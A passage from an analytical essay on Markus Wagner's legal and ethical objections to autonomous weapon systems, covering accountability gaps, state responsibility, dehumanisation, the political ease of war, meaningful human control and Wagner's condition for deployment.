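The last point goes too far. According to AI Standard of Care's *Military AI*, the directive defines these weapons by their ability to select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A missile that attacks any radar of a certain type within a certain area meets this definition, although its behaviour is easy to predict. To use it with care, a commander needs to know the limits of what it will do, but not which radar it will choose.

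The department updated the directive in January 2023. According to AI Standard of Care, the design of a weapon must now allow its users "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, and what is appropriate can vary with the weapon and the setting. Tech4Humanity Lab's *Automating Death* (2025) quotes requirements that bear more directly on Wagner's complaint. The weapons should work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They should also complete an engagement within the time the commander and operator intended, or else break it off or ask the operator for further input.

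Such rules make surprises less likely and give investigators a standard to check against. If nobody tested the weapon against an enemy who adapts, investigators can ask who approved it. But the directive is department policy, not criminal law, so breaching it is not in itself a war crime. Its requirements also concern how a weapon should perform, and they don't settle Wagner's question of who answers when it performs badly.

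### A weapon that fires on wounded soldiers

Much depends on what each person knew, as one of Wagner's own examples shows. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks on soldiers incapacitated by wounds, as long as they do nothing hostile. *Humanity in War*, an article in a military ethics journal, therefore says that an autonomous weapon must reliably distinguish an incapacitated soldier from one who is still fighting. Suppose a commander releases an armed drone over a trench for an hour, and it kills three wounded soldiers lying there who have stopped fighting.

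Somebody may have programmed the drone to kill the wounded. Wagner imagines they might do this because the drone is more useful elsewhere than guarding the wounded, or because they want to frighten onlookers. Whoever gave the instruction and whoever knowingly coded it then acted with intent, as did the commander if she knew of it, so there is no accountability gap in this case, however autonomous the drone is.

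Suppose instead that tests had shown the software treating anyone with a rifle within reach as a fighter. The programmer did what his job allowed and reported the problem. An official who knew of the risk and could have withheld approval approved the drone anyway and put a warning in the manual. If the commander had read the warning and knew that artillery had just hit the trench, she could have waited or sent a piloted drone. She and the official both look reckless, but a court could convict them only if it accepts recklessness as sufficient. If the warning never reached her, there is little case against her.

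Wagner's hard case arises if the software had passed careful tests with wounded soldiers in many positions, but these three were lying in a position the tests had missed. Nobody knew of the fault, and the operator, who was overseeing twenty drones, saw the pictures only after the shots. In that case, no one is guilty of a war crime, even though the law protected the three people killed.

If an investigation after the first unlawful attack established what went wrong, anyone who then sent the drone out with the same software would be taking a known risk. The gap in responsibility is therefore widest the first time a fault appears. It remains if nobody investigates, because the next commander can honestly say that she did not know about the fault. Wagner's demand would be more useful if it included a duty to investigate and pass on the findings, because later commanders could not then claim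 ignorance of them.

### Human mistakes and state responsibility

Kevin Jon Heller, who co-wrote *Beyond the Ban*, answers the argument that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap by comparing them with human soldiers. The American soldiers who mistook the three men's sickles for guns would not have committed a war crime by shooting them if they honestly believed the men were armed, because they would have lacked the required intent. If the law tolerates this when people make the mistake, it is not obvious why the same result should count against autonomous weapons.

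Bo replied to Heller in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025). As her title suggests, she rejects both the contest between humans and machines and the idea that accountability gaps are inevitable. People design, approve and launch an AWS, so its mistakes are also the mistakes of a system that includes people. This is a fair objection to treating the gap as inevitable. Heller's comparison still shows that Wagner needs more than the possibility of killings for which no one is culpable, because war already produces those. He must show that AWS make them more common or harder to investigate. The division of work among programmers, testers and commanders gives some reason to expect this but doesn't prove it.

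The current debate also covers attacks in which a person still makes the decision, where Wagner saw no problem of responsibility. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) see a "dangerous accountability chasm" in the growing use of AI systems that support human decisions, such as Lavender and Gospel in the Gaza conflict. Some writers want strict liability, which requires no proof of a guilty mind. Scharf and Bazzy would prefer that judges adapt command responsibility and accessory liability, which covers people who help others commit crimes. If they are right, having a person make the decision does not by itself make clear who is responsible, and autonomy is only part of the problem Wagner identified.

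A state may be responsible even where no individual is guilty. SIPRI (2022), the Stockholm peace research institute, treats individual criminal responsibility and state responsibility as separate legal frameworks. A state answers for the conduct of its armed forces, and a claimant generally does not have to prove that a particular officer had a guilty mind. In the case of the three wounded soldiers, the state could not escape responsibility by blaming the software, because its own forces chose the drone and launched it. It could still argue that it did not break the law because everyone had taken all feasible care.

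For cases of this kind, Crootof proposes making states accountable for serious violations by AWS through "war torts", by analogy with the civil law under which people claim compensation for accidents. The families of the dead could then receive compensation without proof that anyone had committed a crime, and the state would have a financial reason to correct the software or withdraw it. The proposal would be hard to enforce because international courts usually need a state's consent to hear a case against it.

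State responsibility also would not fully address Wagner's concern about deterrence. He feared that widespread use of AWS could dilute personal responsibility until it did little to deter individuals from unlawful attacks or governments from going to war. The state would pay compensation from public funds, and the official who approved the drone despite the warning would not have to pay any of it.

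## Whether autonomous weapons dehumanise war and make it easier to start

Wagner's two remaining objections would apply even if every attack were lawful. He thought that autonomous weapons would dehumanise war and make it politically easier to start and to prolong.

### What Wagner means by dehumanisation

In 2000 Theodor Meron, later president of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, published an article called "The Humanization of Humanitarian Law". He hoped that the law was leading armies to fight more humanely, and he was encouraged by the international criminal tribunals of the 1990s, which followed the atrocities in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia. Wagner opens the Vanderbilt article with Meron's hope, says that the progress behind it may have been only apparent, and reverses Meron's title for his own.

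In Wagner's work, "dehumanisation" covers three changes. The first is the absence of soldiers from the battlefield, which piloted drones have already brought about on the attacker's side. The second is the absence of humans from the decision to attack. Wagner wrote in 2012 that taking the combatant off the battlefield is problematic in itself, but that AWS go "considerably further" because they also take the combatant out of the decision about a particular situation. The third is a loss of regard for the people under attack. He cites critics who think that physical and emotional distance may make drone operators more willing to attack. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, list him among the writers who fear that AWS will make war more abstract, and so more likely, or more cruel.

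These changes do not always go together. In Rwanda in 1994, people killed their neighbours with machetes, so human presence and human decisions did not guarantee regard for the victims. A drone crew, however, may watch a man for days and come to recognise his children. Wagner needs a reason beyond distance to think that machines will make armies care less about the people they attack.

Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, suggests that soldiers acquire military virtues such as restraint by practising them on the job. If machines take over the decisions, soldiers practise less, and over a long period the virtues lose most of their substance. Güneysu calls this "moral deskilling". Its extent would depend on which tasks the machines take over. An army that used AWS only to shoot down missiles would lose little practice in sparing people,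 while one that used them for patrols could lose a lot.

### Arkin's ethical robots

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued the opposite, that robots could behave more ethically than human soldiers if engineers built the limits of the law into their software. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot, and it does not act out of anger or revenge.

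In the Vanderbilt article, Wagner considers the ethics of AWS separately from their legality and concludes that there are important ethical reasons against using them. His legal argument also implies an answer to Arkin, which is that a robot's lack of anger does not help it work out whom it may attack or how many civilian deaths a target would justify. Sparrow makes a related objection in *Robots and Respect* (2016), where he denies that designing "ethical robots" would avoid the problems that come from a robot's limited ability to tell targets apart.

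Arkin has a better case where soldiers make simple mistakes under pressure. According to Iacovelli in *The Next Drones*, Wagner himself raised such a mistake at the 2012 We Robot conference in Miami. In 1988 an American warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 civilians. Later reports speculated that the officer who gave the order saw an F-14 fighter on the radar because he expected to see one. Iacovelli suggests that a machine might have done better, since an F-14 has a wingspan of 64 feet and the Airbus's was 147 feet. The ship's sensors may not have been able to measure this. But comparing wingspans is the kind of quantitative work that Wagner thinks machines do well, so the example supports Arkin on recognising aircraft, though not on harder judgments.

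### Casualties and the decision to fight

Wagner argues that in a democracy, the sacrifice of the country's own people plays a crucial part in how far the public will support staying in a war. If machines do more of the fighting, fewer soldiers die, and leaders run less political risk in starting or continuing a war. Wagner expected this restraint to weaken considerably over time but not to disappear. At the Miami conference, he added that sending an army of machines might be emotionally easier on the population.

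The argument assumes that fear of casualties on their own side now keeps leaders out of some wars or makes them end others sooner. As evidence, Wagner cites reports of attacks with remotely operated drones that nobody would have launched if the attacker's soldiers had been at risk. All the panellists in Miami agreed that politicians find it easier to commit to military action when it needs fewer ground troops, and Iacovelli gives American operations in Pakistan and Yemen as examples.

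This argument is plausible but has little evidence behind it. Some of the drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen may have replaced raids or bombing by piloted aircraft rather than added to the violence. A proper test would compare what governments did in similar crises with and without such weapons, and neither Wagner nor the panel offered one.

The premise applies almost as well to piloted drones as to AWS, since a crew thousands of miles away is already safe. To that extent, the argument is an objection to remote warfare in general. It may even apply to body armour and high-altitude bombing, which also save soldiers' lives and so lower the political cost of fighting. Few people would want an army to give up body armour for that reason. Richard O'Meara, a general on the Miami panel, said that commanders have a responsibility to return soldiers to their families whole.

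Drones have not replaced the infantry who hold towns and patrol roads, and those soldiers are exposed to ambushes and bombs. Machines that could do this work in large numbers, without a crew for each one, would reduce the political risk of going to war much more than drones have. But Wagner thinks AWS are least able to follow the law in towns full of civilians. The argument that AWS make war easier to start is therefore most important if the technology improves enough to weaken his legal argument, or if governments ignore the law.

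Public concern about civilian casualties can restrain a state, as can casualties on its own side. Wesley Clark, who commanded NATO's forces in the 1999 Kosovo war, complained that public opinion had limited his air strikes, although Serb air defences had not. Wagner cites this in a footnote as an example of how the public's tolerance for civilian casualties can affect the conduct of a war. AWS would not remove that pressure, nor would they protect the attacker's cities from retaliation.

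### Whether a human has to decide

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that nearly every critique of autonomous weapons relies on the idea that they are unacceptable because they are not human. Some critics say that only someone who can suffer psychologically and risk their own life may decide to kill. Heller replies that this would rule out the weapons even if they killed fewer civilians and caused less unnecessary suffering among combatants. Others say that machines cannot follow the law because they lack human understanding and compassion. Heller concludes that in complying with the law "humans are the problem, not the solution", citing psychological research on how bias distorts soldiers' judgment.

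He also denies that an AWS makes a decision in the human sense, because people decide beforehand what kinds of people and objects it will target. He compares it with older weapons such as CAPTOR, a naval mine that releases a homing torpedo, and with "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot into an area without knowing exactly who is there.

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, replied to Heller in a *Harvard National Security Journal* symposium. They argue that critics of autonomous weapons do not need to believe that soldiers are good, because a soldier who fires into an area still understands what it means to kill someone and can take responsibility for it, while a machine cannot. They also question Heller's evidence. One of his figures, a detection rate of nearly 95%, comes from a company's promotional video for a product that finds concealed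 weapons in places like shopping malls.

Their account of Project Maven, an American system that uses AI to suggest targets, is more troubling for both sides. A person still has to approve each target, but may approve as many as 80 in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. That leaves hardly any time to think about the people who will die. The loss of regard that worries Wagner can therefore happen without full autonomy, and a rule that only requires human approval would not prevent it.

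Replying in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) accepts that companies' claims need scrutiny but keeps the comparison with soldiers. He argues that an army may use an AWS in a particular combat situation only if the weapon can comply with the law there at least as well as human soldiers, and that the state wanting to use it must show this. He thinks AWS may soon pass this test in the air and at sea, but that they could take decades to pass it in close fighting in dense cities, or never pass it there.

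Much of the disagreement is about testing. Bo, who also took part in the symposium, objects that an accuracy rate comes from a sample of data and may not hold in new circumstances. Heller answers that armies cannot train soldiers for every circumstance either. He adds that machines can practise in far more situations, and that no exercise can expose a soldier to a realistic fear of death. He is right about fear, but soldiers and machines are less alike than he suggests. A soldier in an unfamiliar village can draw on a lifetime of experience outside the army, including some idea of how a frightened father behaves, while a machine has only its training and programming.

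Heller's test also doesn't address the argument that AWS make war politically easier to start. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a war fought by soldiers kills 1,000 civilians and the same war fought with AWS kills 600. If a government fights two such wars instead of one because AWS make them politically easier to start, 1,200 civilians die. Heller describes his argument as consequentialist, meaning that he judges AWS by their results, which include the number of wars.

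### The freedom not to shoot

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue in *Programmed to Obey* that there would be a strong reason to object to AWS even if they followed the law better than soldiers. The law of war permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but does not oblige them to. A sniper who sees an enemy soldier washing in a river may lawfully shoot him or let him live. An AWS would systematically use force to the full extent the law allows. Shany and Shereshevsky consider the freedom to refrain fundamental to human dignity and to keeping some humanity in war.

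They use this to support a requirement of "meaningful human control", under which people must make, or be closely involved in, decisions that may lead to deaths. They find some support for it in the general principles of IHL and more in human rights law. They thank Wagner, among others, for comments on earlier drafts, though this does not show that he agrees with them.

The argument gives a clearer reason than Wagner's own to care that no human makes the decision, because it would still apply even if the software improved. An engineer could program a machine to spare anyone washing in a river. That would save the man, but only because somebody had foreseen his situation, whereas the sniper can respond to one that nobody foresaw.

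The value of this freedom is harder to judge. The mercy that Shany and Shereshevsky have in mind goes beyond what the law requires, so it mainly helps enemy soldiers, whom the law allows to be attacked. If AWS killed fewer civilians, refusing to use them could mean accepting more civilian deaths so that soldiers can still choose to spare combatants. The case for refusing would then depend partly on how often soldiers show such mercy.

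### Wagner's condition for deployment

Wagner ends the Vanderbilt article by recommending that no country deploy a fully autonomous system until the country developing it has established that the system is lawful, and until the ethical and political questions have satisfactory answers that the international community would generally support.

Wagner's condition differs from the treaty ban that campaigners and some scholars already wanted. Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that fully autonomous weapons would lack the human qualities that the law demands and would probably violate the Martens Clause. This provision, dating from 1899, protects people under "the laws of humanity" and the public conscience where no specific rule applies. Asaro also argued for an international prohibition in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012). David Akerson, writing in the same book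 as Wagner, compared offensive AWS with blinding weapons, which states had banned because they found them repulsive. A ban of this kind would apply however well the machines performed, whereas a particular system could meet Wagner's condition. That condition would not bind anyone unless states adopted it.

It also requires more than a weapons review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which covers only the legality of using a weapon, not whether it would make war easier to start. Wagner doubted that the reviews work well even on legal questions. In *How Law and Autonomy (Should) Interact in War and Peace*, his 2019 post on Boothby's book, he notes that lawyers have long regarded the review obligations as not very effective. He adds that front-line technicians will almost certainly be unable to understand the code behind an autonomous weapon's decisions. The United States signed the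 protocol but never ratified it, although the panellists in Miami considered its rules binding on all states as customary law.

The wording of Wagner's recommendation has two weaknesses. It leaves the country developing a weapon to judge whether its own system meets the condition, even though that country's government wants the weapon. It also does not specify how to determine what the international community "would" generally support. The evidence might be a United Nations vote, a treaty or simply an absence of protest. Article 36 is broader in one respect, because it also covers weapons that a state buys from abroad, while Wagner's wording places the duty on the country that develops them.

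### Whether the law should come first

Wagner requires answers before deployment, which gives the law a chance to shape the technology. He returns to this question in the 2019 post, writing that law has mostly lagged behind technology and that one of the most important questions in the field is whether it must always follow or can take an active part. Boothby favours California's approach to driverless cars, in which the authorities first examine what the technology can do and then decide whether it is acceptable, though he calls this a "somewhat cold application" of legal logic.

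Wagner does not reject the approach, but he wants Boothby to look more closely at its implications for weapons that routinely take human lives. He warns that it may be hard to "put the genie back in the bottle", especially once AWS have made war politically easier. A government that has come to rely on them would have to accept more casualties among its own soldiers to give them up. Boothby expects that automation in surgery, aviation and road traffic may make people less uneasy about automation in weapons, so public resistance could fade while lawyers are still assessing the technology.

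Governments have been slow to regulate autonomous weapons. According to Shany and Shereshevsky, governments negotiate mainly through a group of government experts formed in 2016 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed in 2018 that the group negotiate a binding agreement to ensure meaningful human control. The United States maintained in 2020 that existing humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons. In 2025 Shany and Shereshevsky still thought a new treaty unlikely.

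In 2023 the convention's member states told the group to formulate elements of an international instrument and report to a review conference in 2026. They left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules.

Even a nonbinding text would make Wagner's condition easier to apply, because it would record what governments generally support and other states could check a developer's claims against it. But a state that disliked the text could still deploy its weapons. The group's mandate also does not stop anyone from deploying AWS while the experts work, whereas Wagner wanted the answers before deployment.
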